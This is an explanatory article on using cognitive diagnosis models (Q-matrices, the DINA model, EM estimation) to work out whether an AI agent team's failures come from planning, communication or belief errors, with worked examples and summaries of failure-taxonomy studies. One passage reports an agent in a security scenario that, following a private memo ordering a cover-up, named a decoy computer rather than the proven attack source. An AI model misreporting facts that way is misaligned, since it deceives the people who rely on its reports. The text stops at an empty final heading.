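# Diagnosing which component skill caused an agent team's failure

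## What a skill diagnosis is and what question it answers

A skill diagnosis is an inference from a pattern of passes and failures to the component skills that a test-taker has or lacks. Educational researchers developed the method for students. A pupil who solves seven of ten arithmetic problems may be unable to borrow in subtraction or unable to reduce a fraction, and the teacher needs to know which to decide what to teach. The statistical models used for this are called cognitive diagnosis models. A similar problem arises with agent teams, in which several AI agents, usually language models with roles and tools, work on one task and exchange messages. When a team fails, the result alone does not show whether planning, communication or a false belief caused the failure.

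In an invented example, a team of three agents must recommend a hall for a 200-person conference on 14 May within a fixed budget. A planner splits the work into steps, a searcher looks things up on the web, and a writer produces the final text. A program then compares the team's answer with the one hall that meets every condition. The team recommends Hall A, which is closed for repairs that week, so the team fails.

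At least three different failures could have produced this same recommendation, word for word. The planner may have left out a step for checking dates, so the searcher compared prices and capacities, as instructed, and no agent looked at the calendar. That would be a planning failure. Or the plan included the step, and the searcher found the closure notice but left it out of its message to the writer, which would be a communication failure. Or the plan was sound and the notice reached the writer, but the writer had earlier noted Hall A as free and kept treating it as free. That would be a belief error, which means acting on a false or outdated view of the world, or of what a teammate knows or intends.

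Reading the agents' messages would settle some of these cases, but not all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends searching conversation logs for signs of communication breakdown, but describes two kinds of breakdown that may leave no obvious sign there. An agent can misread a teammate's message without realizing it, or fail to contact a teammate when it should. In the hall example, a missing message could mean that the searcher failed to send it or that the planner never assigned any agent to report closures.

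A skill diagnosis draws on more than the one failure. It uses the results of the same team on many tasks, and "the same team" needs a strict meaning here. A *team configuration* is one fixed choice of models, roles, prompts and tools, and it takes the place of the student. An engineer who swaps the searcher's model or rewrites the planner's prompt has made a new configuration. A *task* is what a team attempts and an evaluator scores; a *run* is one attempt by one configuration at one task. Because language models' outputs vary from one sample to the next, a configuration can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. A *skill* is a component ability that a task may require, here planning, communication or belief tracking. The *skill profile* of a configuration lists the skills it has and lacks, each coded 1 or 0, so that (1, 1, 0) stands for a team that can plan and communicate but does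 not keep its beliefs accurate. (The testing literature calls tasks "items" and skills "attributes".)

The evaluator also has to supply a table of which task needs which skill. This table is the *Q-matrix*. It has a row for each task and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the task needs the skill. For the invented team it might look like this:

| Task | Planning | Communication | Belief tracking |
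|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule: put twelve bookings in a workable order, with all facts visible to every agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay: follow a ready-made plan and pass on a price that only the searcher can see | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall: recommend a hall for 14 May | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose for now that luck plays no part, so a configuration passes a task exactly when it has every skill the task needs. A configuration that passes Schedule and Relay but fails Hall must then lack belief tracking, because its two passes show that it has the other skills. A configuration that passes only Relay lacks planning, but its belief tracking remains unknown because it would fail Hall either way. Three skills allow eight profiles, but these three tasks can produce only five patterns of results, so some profiles give the same results however often the team repeats the tasks.

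Real results involve luck, so a cognitive diagnosis model includes, for each task, the chance of failing despite having every required skill (a *slip*) and the chance of passing despite lacking at least one (a *guess*). For each configuration, the model outputs a probability for each skill or each skill profile. The analyst usually rounds these probabilities to a list of ones and zeros.

### A lasting weakness and the cause of one failure

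An engineer who asks why an agent team failed may want to know which skill the configuration generally lacks, in order to decide whether to replace a model or rewrite a prompt. The engineer may instead want to know which agent made which error at which step of a particular run. Finding that out is called *failure attribution*.

The skill that caused a particular failure may not be one the configuration is generally weak in. A configuration with good belief tracking can still occasionally act on stale notes and fail as a result. The hall task may also fail because the planner forgot the calendar, before any outdated belief could do damage, even in a configuration with poor belief tracking.

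Failure attribution and skill diagnosis also use different evidence. Failure attribution needs a record of the run. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), for example, the diagnostic system MAScope first uses the execution trace to reconstruct which agents communicate with which. A lower-cost language model then diagnoses the failure from the trace, the communication structure and the failure patterns associated with that structure. A basic cognitive diagnosis model uses only the Q-matrix and the passes and failures on many tasks, without a transcript.

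Such a model can give only a probability for a single run. Suppose a configuration without belief tracking fails the hall task in 90 runs out of 100, and an otherwise identical configuration with the skill fails it in 10. If having the skill never turns a pass into a failure, about 80 of the 90 failures would not have happened with the skill. The chance that the missing skill made the difference in any one of the 90 failed runs is then about 89 percent. The pass rates don't show which ten or so failures would have happened anyway, and the probability is lower if the diagnosis of the configuration is itself uncertain.

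Diagnosing a lasting weakness also assumes that the test-taker's ability stays the same during the test. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists this constant ability among the field's basic assumptions. It is reasonable for students over an hour or two, and for an agent team as long as the configuration stays fixed and each run starts afresh. A team that carries notes from one run to the next may improve during the test, and its early and late results would then reflect different levels of ability.

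### Origins in educational testing

For most of the twentieth century, test theorists tried to measure each person with a single number. Wang and colleagues trace item response theory to the work of Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch in the 1950s and 1960s. The theory relates the chance of a correct answer to the person's ability and to features of the question, such as its difficulty. In its basic form, it estimates one overall ability for each student, which places students on a scale but doesn't show what each of them cannot do.

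Kikumi Tatsuoka's Q-matrix, published in 1983, linked each question to particular skills. It was part of the rule-space model, which uses students' patterns of answers to sort them into groups that have mastered different sets of skills. Tatsuoka developed the model at the Educational Testing Service, and by 2002 the College Board was starting to use it for diagnostic reports alongside SAT scores, according to Teachers College's *Kikumi Tatsuoka*. One way to check such a diagnosis is to teach the skill that seems to be missing and see whether that helps. Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka (1992), in *A Psychometrically Sound Cognitive Diagnostic Model*, used the effect of remediation as this check and concluded that the model could diagnose students' states of knowledge effectively. For an agent team, the equivalent check would be to repair the skill that the diagnosis identifies and run the tasks again.

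Later authors usually credit the DINA model to Junker and Sijtsma's *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions* (2001). The name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" refers to the model's main assumption, that a test-taker needs all the skills a task requires. Jimmy de la Torre's generalised version, G-DINA (2011), drops this assumption and lets each combination of the required skills have its own chance of success.

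Education researchers have since fitted these models to large groups. Le, Nissen and colleagues (2025), in *Applying cognitive diagnostic models to mechanics concept inventories*, used DINA to assess four skills, including algebra and the use of vectors, in 19,889 students who had taken one of three standard physics tests. In *Unpacking the cognitive complexity of EFL listening*, G-DINA fitted best of five models for 4,612 Chinese college students taking an English listening test. But Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, say the models are largely unused in practice because building the Q-matrix requires someone to decide which skills each question requires.

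### Why a total score cannot do this work

A total score shows how many tasks a configuration passed but not which ones. In the three-task example, a configuration that passes only Schedule and one that passes only Relay both score one out of three, but the first needs help with communication and the second with planning. Le and colleagues make the same criticism of physics tests, where an overall score indicates how well prepared a class is but does not help the instructor identify which skills students still need.

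AI agents with the same overall score can differ widely in component skills. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on 240 tasks covering eight dimensions of teamwork, and took the mean of the eight dimension scores as the overall score. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both average about 76.5. But Gemini 4 Argon scores 67 on keeping a distracted team on track, compared with 94 for GPT-6 Astra, and 98 on taking over flawed work from a weaker model, compared with 84 for GPT-6 Astra.

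The meaning of a total also depends on the mix of tasks. A team that plans badly will look weak on a benchmark where half the problems involve scheduling, but strong on one made up of relay problems. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score rests on some theory of capability, stated or not, and that plain averaging treats all questions as equally informative. They present cognitive diagnosis as one of several alternatives. In their example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer alone does not show which skill is missing.

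An evaluator can report a separate score for each skill when each task tests one skill and little else. Wu and colleagues design their tests this way. A scripted teammate creates one particular difficulty, and a model's result counts only on tasks that the model can solve alone when it has all the facts. However, this measures one model among fixed partners. The hall task can't be scored this way because it needs planning, communication and belief tracking at once, and a failure on it would lower all three scores. Cognitive diagnosis models suit tasks of this kind, but their conclusions depend on the Q-matrix being right.

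### From students to teams

Until recently, the test-taker in this literature was always one person. In *Teamwork Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted diagnosis models for teamwork to data from 67 pairs of university students, and knew of no earlier ones. The students solved nine visual reasoning puzzles alone and another nine in their pairs. For the joint puzzles they sat back to back, and some parts of each puzzle were visible to only one partner. The models estimate which of five reasoning skills each student has and, separately, how well the two work together.

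A companion paper, *Teamwork cognitive diagnostic modeling with higher-order cognitive interaction between team members* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave each pair of students a skill profile of its own. In pair 56, each student solved six of the nine individual puzzles, yet the model credited one with all five skills and the other with only three. In pairs 2 and 15, every student had all five skills, but each pair as a team lacked the fourth skill. A team's profile is therefore not simply the sum of its members' profiles, which is a reason to treat an agent team's whole configuration as the test-taker.

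Pairs 2 and 15 also show that a profile does not identify a cause, since they had the same team profile but worked very differently. The students in pair 2 talked a good deal and gave identical answers to all nine joint puzzles, several of them wrong, which the 2025 paper interprets as good communication with a possibly mistaken shared understanding. Those in pair 15 hardly spoke and worked almost independently. The profiles themselves can also be wrong. In simulations with ten individual puzzles per person, the model recovered a person's complete five-skill profile only about 60 percent of the time.

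For AI agent teams, the approach is so far only a proposal. Searches in December 2026 found no published study that fits a cognitive diagnosis model to the results of such teams. Of the closest studies, *SkillEval* (2026) and *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) diagnose single language models, while *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) uses several language models to diagnose students. A method built for people also may not carry over unchanged. Cognitive diagnosis models treat a slip as random noise, but Jo and Wilson point out that AI systems often fail systematically, for instance when someone rewords a question. If the invented team fails the hall task every time the date is written "14/5" and never when it is written "14 May", a diagnosis model with no column for reading dates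 may attribute those failures to one of the three skills it does include.

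## Telling planning, communication and belief errors apart

To assign a failure to the right skill, observers must agree on what counts as a planning, communication or belief error. Published lists of agent-team failures use different categories, and none defines exactly these three, so the definitions below are provisional. Here, an agent's "belief" is whatever it treats as true in its notes, messages or answers. An observer can identify that without deciding whether a language model really believes anything.

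| Error | What an observer would need to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The division of work, the order of steps or the rule for stopping would have failed the task even if every agent had done its part and everything in the planner's notes had been true | The plan contains the missing step and an agent skipped it, or the same planner writes an adequate plan once someone corrects a false fact in its notes |
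| Communication | An agent held a fact that a teammate needed, and either did not send it or sent it in a message that the teammate took to mean something else | The sender never had the fact, or the teammate later restated it correctly |
| Belief | An agent acted on a false or outdated view of the world or of a teammate after receiving the facts that correct it | The correcting facts never reached the agent, or an instruction explains the action |

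On these definitions, communication is complete once the teammate can restate the fact. If the writer in the hall example replies that Hall A is closed that week but still recommends it, communication worked and the error is a belief error. If the writer never mentions the closure, the record may not show whether communication or belief failed. An engineer could then restart the run from that point and ask the writer about Hall A. A single run can also contain several errors.

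### Four hard cases

A searcher that never sends the closure notice makes a communication error, but it may have kept quiet because it wrongly assumed the writer already knew, which would also be a belief error. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* treats communication failure and deficient theory of mind (a poor model of what others know, want or will do) as separate problems, yet its descriptions of both include agents that fail to share what they know. An observer needs further evidence to diagnose a belief error as well, such as an earlier message in which the writer asked whether Hall A was free. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which both agents were at fault. An agent in charge of a phone service did not tell its supervisor agent the required username format, the supervisor did not ask,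 and the logins kept failing.

A teammate can also receive a message and misread it. In an invented example from the same risk report, an agent managing a power grid announces that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout. The second agent acted on a false belief, but so does every agent that misreads a message. If all such cases counted as belief errors, no observer could tell communication errors from belief errors. The working definition of a belief error therefore requires that the correcting facts have reached the agent.

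Sometimes an agent reads a fact correctly and does not use it. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which the agents worked for different people or organisations. In one run, a merchant told a shopping agent that new stock would take 18 days. The agent noted that a warehouse manifest showed units available, but abandoned the purchase anyway. This counts as a belief error because the agent recorded the contradiction, which shows that communication had worked. A similar-looking case in a security scenario was not a belief error. The agent received proof of which computer an attack had come from, but reported a decoy because it had a private memo with orders to cover up the truth.

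In the last case, the plan would be sound if the planner's beliefs were true. The planner's notes list every hall as free on 14 May, so it leaves out the date check. To find out whether planning failed, an engineer can correct the notes and let the same planner try again. If the new plan avoids Hall A, the fault was in the notes. It was a belief error if news of the closure had reached the planner, and a communication error if it hadn't. Shekkizhar and colleagues found real cases like this. One agent reported that it had no web access because its built-in browser was switched off, although it could fetch web pages through a script. A team that divides its work around such a report is planning reasonably from a false premise.

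### What published failure labels record

Several later studies of agent teams use Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). To build it, six experts read 150 run records, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five agent systems and noted what had gone wrong, without fixing categories in advance. Three annotators then independently labelled five runs at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two systems that were not used to build the taxonomy, human annotators reached 0.79.

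OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 runs from seven systems. It agreed with the human annotators at a kappa of 0.77. Its accuracy was 94 percent, but this overstates how well it detects failures, because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. It found 77 percent of the failures the humans had marked.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues, such as repeating finished steps or disobeying the task's specification, make up about 44 percent of the labels. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32 percent and includes withholding information, ignoring a teammate's input and acting against one's own reasoning. Task verification failures, where agents stop too early or check their work badly, make up the remaining 24 percent. The percentages for the 14 modes total about 100, so they appear to be shares of all labels, not of runs. The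 teams ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stronger models may fail in different proportions.

No MAST mode corresponds to a planning error or a belief error as defined above. Step repetition, the most common mode at 15.7 percent, could come from a bad plan or from an agent losing track of what the team has already done. Information withholding is a communication error, while verification failures belong to none of the three skills. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can result from a teammate withholding it, an agent ignoring it, or the agent losing part of the conversation history. An analyst therefore can't get a skill profile by adding up MAST labels.

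Agreement is also lower when annotators have to name one main cause. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and had three annotators choose a primary one for each failed run. Their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two annotators. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models used as judges also disagreed about detailed causes of failure, even with identical inputs and definitions.

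*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that concentrates on communication. The researchers ran teams of mostly three, five or seven agents on 7,300 task instances, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming. The agents usually answered alone in the first round, then revised their answers after seeing their teammates' answers. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round. Language models sorted the errors in these 3,211 runs into six broad categories, and a run could receive several labels. Failure to recover from an error appeared in 3,046 runs and flawed consensus in 2,677, but failure to exchange or challenge reasoning appeared in only 456. Three people also labelled each of 200 randomly chosen runs. The automatic labels matched their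 agreed labels well, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false labels) of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones.

The two taxonomies treat the four hard cases very differently:

| Case | Working definition | Nearest MAST mode, share of labels | Nearest label in Pitre and colleagues, runs out of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact never sent | Communication | Information withholding, 0.85% | Poor information sharing, 29 |
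| Sent but misread | Communication | Failure to ask for clarification, 6.8% | Interpretation mismatch, 98 |
| Read but not used | Belief | Ignored another agent's input, 1.9% | Corrective signal ignored, 494 |
| Sound plan, false belief | Belief or communication | None | None |

The low count for poor information sharing partly reflects the design. In most of these debates, every agent automatically saw the others' answers and explanations, so agents had few chances to withhold anything. The agents were also answering the same question, so they had little work to divide, and the taxonomy has no planning category. Other taxonomies that Pitre and colleagues list do have one, usually beside tool use or execution. Another label, applied to 300 runs, covers tool results that agents ignored or did not share, so it combines a belief error with a communication error.

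Finding an error in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues also used a labelling model, without access to the outcomes, to examine 500 runs that ended with the right answer, and 91.2 percent of them contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures, at 35 percent. Teams persisted in a wrong interpretation after a correction in 8 percent of successes and 60 percent of failures, so this error distinguishes failed runs from successful ones much better than reasoning errors do.

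Observers can classify errors more confidently when the evaluator controls what each agent knows. In *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each agent holds one part of the data for a computing problem, such as finding the largest number in a list, and every agent must submit the answer for the whole problem. The researchers ran the benchmark's 30 tasks in 54 combinations of model, team size and means of communication. They used rules to detect three kinds of failure in the logs, and two annotators reviewed a sample, with a kappa of 0.87.

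| Outcome | Runs | Share of classified runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 153 | 50.8% |
| Premature submission: an agent answers before hearing from enough teammates | 112 | 37.2% |
| Consensus failure: the agents submit different answers | 90 | 29.9% |
| Computation error: the data arrived but the answer is wrong | 86 | 28.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some runs had more than one kind of failure. For example, 67 runs had both premature submission and consensus failure.

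A fault in any of the three skills could cause consensus failure. Premature submission is also ambiguous. In one run, an agent submitted after contacting only 28 of 100 agents and answered 208 instead of 114. It may have had a poor stopping rule or wrongly believed that it had enough data. Computation errors are less ambiguous because the log records that all the data arrived, which rules out communication. One team submitted 619 instead of 620 after a slip in the final addition. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information competently but often fail to combine it, and the three-skill Q-matrix has no column for this fourth ability.

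### Is belief tracking one skill or two?

The shopping agent saw the contradiction and gave up anyway, which suggests that knowing something and acting on it may be separate abilities. Researchers on theory of mind in language models make a related distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what a partner will do, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It compared BayesBeliefAgent with an existing system, ProAgent. Both agents are based on language models, and each was paired with unfamiliar partners that favoured different kitchen jobs. BayesBeliefAgent estimates which job its partner is doing from the partner's visible actions. When a new action contradicts a stable and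 confident estimate, the agent interrupts its own job and plans again. The researchers recorded a *belief-action gap* whenever an agent had correctly identified its partner's job but still chose or continued one that duplicated that job or did not fit with it.

In the open kitchen layout, BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent identified their partner's job almost equally often, with accuracies of 0.79 and 0.78, but their gap rates were 0.20 and 0.41. In a ring-shaped kitchen, both had an accuracy of 0.71, with gap rates of 0.28 and 0.38. In a third layout, which forces the players to depend on each other, the gap rates were closer, at 0.42 and 0.47. Goel and colleagues define the gap rate in two ways, once as a share of all decisions and once as a share of those made with a correct belief. If the 0.41 is a share of all decisions, ProAgent acted badly in about 53 percent of the cases where it correctly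 identified its partner's job (0.41 divided by 0.78).

They also tested the agent when it used its estimate in only one way. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the average reward was 1,190 when the agent only added the estimate to the planner's prompt, 1,405 when it only used the estimate to trigger interruptions, 1,533 when it did both, and 1,080 when it did neither. The standard deviations were all above 400, and with one group in the ring kitchen the version that did neither scored highest, so the rewards are weaker evidence than the gap rates.

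For an engineer, these results favour treating estimating a partner's job and acting on that estimate as two skills, because they need different repairs. An agent that has the partner's job right but keeps its old plan would gain little from a better estimate. It needs a rule for when to replan, which could just as well count as part of planning. The case for two skills is still incomplete. The experiment covers only one game, and it shows agents with equally good beliefs acting differently, but not agents with different beliefs that are equally good at acting on them.

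A test with three columns can keep belief tracking as one skill if the definition requires a configuration both to keep its view of its teammate up to date and to act on that view. When the skill is missing, the test doesn't show which part failed. An engineer can find out by asking the agent during a run what it thinks its teammate is doing, then comparing the answer with the agent's next action.

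### What a diagnosis model requires of its skills

A cognitive diagnosis model can use the three skills only if they are distinct, few, stable across tasks and reasonable to treat as present or absent.

The three skills can be distinct even if they are correlated, and configurations built on stronger models will probably be better at all of them. But the results can show which skill is missing only if some tasks require one skill without another and some configurations have one without another. Communication is the easiest to separate, because an evaluator can decide which agent holds which fact and check whether it reached the others. Planning and belief tracking are harder to separate from each other, since a plan depends on what the planner believes. An evaluator can give every agent all the facts in planning tasks and a ready-made plan in belief tasks. Failure labels suggest that the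 remaining overlap is moderate. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between their three failure categories, though individual failure modes with similar symptoms correlated by as much as 0.63.

Every added skill doubles the number of possible profiles. Three skills keep that number manageable but may not cover everything that goes wrong. Agent teams also fail at calculation and at checking their work. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent returned to a source to test a teammate's factual claim. Splitting belief tracking in two would add another skill, and some evidence suggests that planning is also two abilities. The alternative to adding skills is to choose tasks in which the calculation is trivial and the sources are reliable, so that calculation and checking rarely matter.

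Whether a diagnosis holds across tasks is more doubtful. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that whether an agent contacted its teammates depended largely on whether the prompt said that a teammate held the missing documents. Rewording the prompt could therefore change whether the same configuration seems to have the communication skill. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studied agents that can consult stronger models, found that agents ignored advice much more often on software repair than on a second benchmark, τ²-bench. It also notes that some communication failures can occur only when agents communicate, so profiles from different set-ups are hard to compare. An evaluator can hold wording and set-up constant, but the diagnosis then applies only to tasks of that kind.

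Treating a skill as present or absent is the roughest of these approximations. Liu and colleagues compared teams with a single agent that had all the data, which separates the effect of working together from the difficulty of the problem. On tasks where one agent can collect everyone's results, a pair of agents running GPT-OSS-120B lost 15 percent of the single agent's success rate. On tasks where any agent may need data from any other, the pair lost 49 percent. Coordination got worse as the tasks demanded more of it. A 1 for communication can therefore mean only that the configuration communicates well enough for tasks about as demanding as those in the test. If the test mixes easy and hard communication tasks, a configuration of middling ability will pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones, and a model with a single communication column can fit that pattern only as luck or as the lack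 of some other skill.

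## The DINA model: from passes and failures to a skill profile

The three-task example above assumed that a configuration passes a task exactly when it has every skill the task needs. The DINA model keeps this rule and adds two error rates for each task. DINA is a special case of many broader cognitive diagnosis models, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The formula

The model starts from the *ideal response*, for which statisticians use the Greek letter η (eta). It is 1 if the configuration has every skill the task requires and 0 if it lacks at least one. Let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be the configuration's ones and zeros for planning, communication and belief tracking, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the task's row in the Q-matrix. Then

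η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × α₃^q₃

A skill the task does not need has the exponent 0 and contributes a factor of 1, whether or not the configuration has it. A required skill contributes 1 if the configuration has it and 0 if it doesn't. For Relay, which needs only communication, η equals α₂. For Hall, which needs all three skills, η is 0 if any one of them is missing.

The slip rate *s* is the probability of failing when η is 1, and the guess rate *g* is the probability of passing when η is 0. The chance of passing is therefore

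P(pass) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

The exponents reduce the formula to 1 − s when η = 1 and to g when η = 0. Each task has its own slip and guess rates, so the model has two parameters per task, however many skills the task requires.

*DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* (de la Torre, 2009) fitted the model to the answers of 2,144 middle school students to 15 fraction problems. The problem 7 3/5 − 4/5 requires three of the five skills in the Q-matrix: subtracting basic fractions, separating a whole number from a fraction, and borrowing from the whole. Students with all three skills had an estimated 87 percent chance of answering correctly (a slip rate of 0.13), and students who lacked at least one had a chance of about 3 percent (a guess rate of 0.03).

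Analysts usually also require 1 − s to be larger than g, as *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) notes. Without that condition, having the required skills could lower the chance of passing.

### From results to a profile

The formula runs from a known profile to a chance of passing. A diagnosis has to go the other way, and Bayes' rule does this. The analyst first works out how probable the observed results would be under each possible profile. Given the profile, the model treats results on different tasks as independent, so this probability is a product with one factor per task:

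L(results | profile) = product over tasks of P(pass) for each pass and 1 − P(pass) for each failure

The analyst then multiplies by the share of configurations that have the profile, and divides by the sum of the same products over all profiles:

P(profile | results) = share × L(results | profile) ÷ sum of share × L over all profiles

Suppose that each of the three skills is present in 80 percent of configurations, independently of the others, and that every task has slip and guess rates of 0.1. A configuration fails Hall, and the analyst knows nothing else about it. The eight profiles fall into four groups:

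| Skills missing | Profiles | Share of each | Chance of failing Hall | Product | Probability of each after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.512 | 0.1 | 0.0512 | 0.104 |
| One | 3 | 0.128 | 0.9 | 0.1152 | 0.235 |
| Two | 3 | 0.032 | 0.9 | 0.0288 | 0.059 |
| Three | 1 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 0.0072 | 0.015 |

The products for all eight profiles add up to 0.4904, the overall chance of failing Hall. Dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. Planning is missing in four of the eight profiles, and their probabilities add up to about 0.37, compared with 0.20 before the failure. The same is true of communication and belief tracking, so the failure gives no reason to repair one skill before another. There is also a probability of about 0.10 that the configuration has all three skills and slipped.

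We now add three single-skill tasks: Schedule for planning, Relay for communication, and a new one, Update, for belief tracking. In Update, every agent has a ready-made plan and automatically receives every message, but a price changes halfway through. The configuration passes Schedule and Update but fails Relay and Hall.

| Profile (planning, communication, belief) | Share | Schedule passed | Relay failed | Update passed | Hall failed | Product | Probability |
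|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.512 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00415 | 0.044 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.128 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08398 | 0.884 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.128 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00104 | 0.011 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.128 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00104 | 0.011 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00233 | 0.025 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.032 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00233 | 0.025 |
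| (0, 1, 0) | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 | < 0.001 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00006 | 0.001 |

Adding up the probabilities of the four profiles without communication gives a probability of about 0.93 that communication is missing. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for planning and about 0.04 for belief tracking.

From the single-skill tasks alone, the probability that communication is missing would be 0.69, because one failed run of Relay could easily be a slip. The failure on Hall raises it to 0.93, since the other two explanations for that failure are already unlikely. If the configuration had passed Hall, the probability would have dropped to 0.21. An analyst can therefore learn a good deal about one skill from a task that needs several, once other tasks have shown that the rest are probably present.

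Junker and Sijtsma showed more generally that a result changes the odds that a test-taker has a skill only if the task requires that skill and the test-taker has all the other skills the task requires. The size of the change depends on the slip and guess rates. If both are 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds by 9 and a failure divides them by 9, an 81-fold difference. Junker and Sijtsma's own data were much less informative. They fitted DINA to 417 children's answers to nine reasoning tasks, two of which no child passed. On the other seven, the estimated slip rates were just under one half and the guess rates ranged from 0.36 to 0.66. Passing instead of failing one of these tasks multiplied the odds by between 0.55 and 1.85, so for at least one of them a pass counted slightly against having the skill.

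The diagnosis also depends on the assumed share of configurations with each profile. Suppose that 80 percent of configurations have all three skills and the other 20 percent have none. Each skill is still present in 80 percent of configurations, but the same four results now give a probability of only 0.20 that communication is missing, because no configuration lacks communication alone. DINA does not require skills to be independent, and de la Torre describes a version in which every skill depends on one general ability. For three skills, that version uses four parameters instead of seven freely varying shares.

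### Estimating the error rates and the shares

The worked example assumed that the slip rates, guess rates and shares were known. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them from the same passes and failures. With four tasks and three skills, there are 15 numbers to estimate: four slip rates, four guess rates and seven of the eight shares. The eighth share follows from the other seven because the shares add up to 1.

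The usual method looks for the numbers that make the observed results most probable. For one configuration, the probability of its results is the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. Multiplying these sums over all configurations gives the likelihood of the whole data set:

L(all results) = product over configurations of [ sum over profiles of share × L(results | profile) ]

Finding the maximum looks circular. If the analyst knew every configuration's profile, estimating the slip rate of Hall would be a matter of counting how often configurations with all three skills failed it. If the analyst knew the error rates and shares, Bayes' rule would supply the profiles. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

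1. The analyst picks starting values for the slip and guess rates and for the shares.
2. In the expectation step, Bayes' rule gives each configuration a probability for each profile. For each task, the analyst adds these up to get the expected number of configurations with all the required skills, the expected number without them, and the expected number of passes in both groups.
3. In the maximisation step, the new slip rate is the expected proportion of failures in the first group, and the new guess rate is the expected proportion of passes in the second.
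4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates hardly change. De la Torre stopped when no estimate moved by more than 0.0001.

The configuration in the worked example has a 0.044 probability of having all three skills, so for Hall it counts as 0.044 of a configuration in the first group and 0.956 in the second. Suppose 50 configurations add up to 20 in the first group, with 17 expected passes, and 30 in the second, with 6 expected passes. The new slip rate is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15, and the new guess rate is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20. These rates change every configuration's probabilities in the next round.

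De la Torre's algorithm kept the shares fixed. He pointed out that updating them in every round gives better estimates when the assumed shares are far from the true ones. The update replaces each profile's share with the current probability that a configuration has that profile, averaged over all configurations.

An analyst could instead assign each configuration to its single most likely profile and estimate everything together. De la Torre warns that this may give inconsistent estimates, which can stay wrong however many test-takers there are. Summing over profiles avoids the problem, but the sum has too many terms when there are many skills. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* works with 28 skills, which allow more than 268 million profiles, so Liu, Xu and Gu estimate the profiles directly and rely on having very many models and questions.

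With enough data, the algorithm recovers the slip and guess rates accurately. De la Torre simulated 100 data sets, each with 2,000 test-takers, 30 tasks and five skills, and set all slip and guess rates to 0.2. The average estimate was 0.20 for every rate except one, which was 0.21. Slip rates were hardest to estimate for complex tasks, because only test-takers with all the required skills can slip. The standard error of the slip rate rose from about 0.015 for single-skill tasks to 0.030 for three-skill tasks, while that of the guess rate fell from 0.015 to 0.010. Every profile was equally common in the simulation, so about 1,000 test-takers had the skill for a single-skill task, but only about 250 had all the skills for a three-skill task. An evaluator of agent teams will have far fewer than 2,000 configurations, and perhaps only a handful with every skill that Hall requires.

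The algorithm can also return one set of estimates when others fit the data equally well. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (Gu and Xu, 2017) proves exactly which Q-matrices rule this out.

### What the model assumes, and how agent teams can break it

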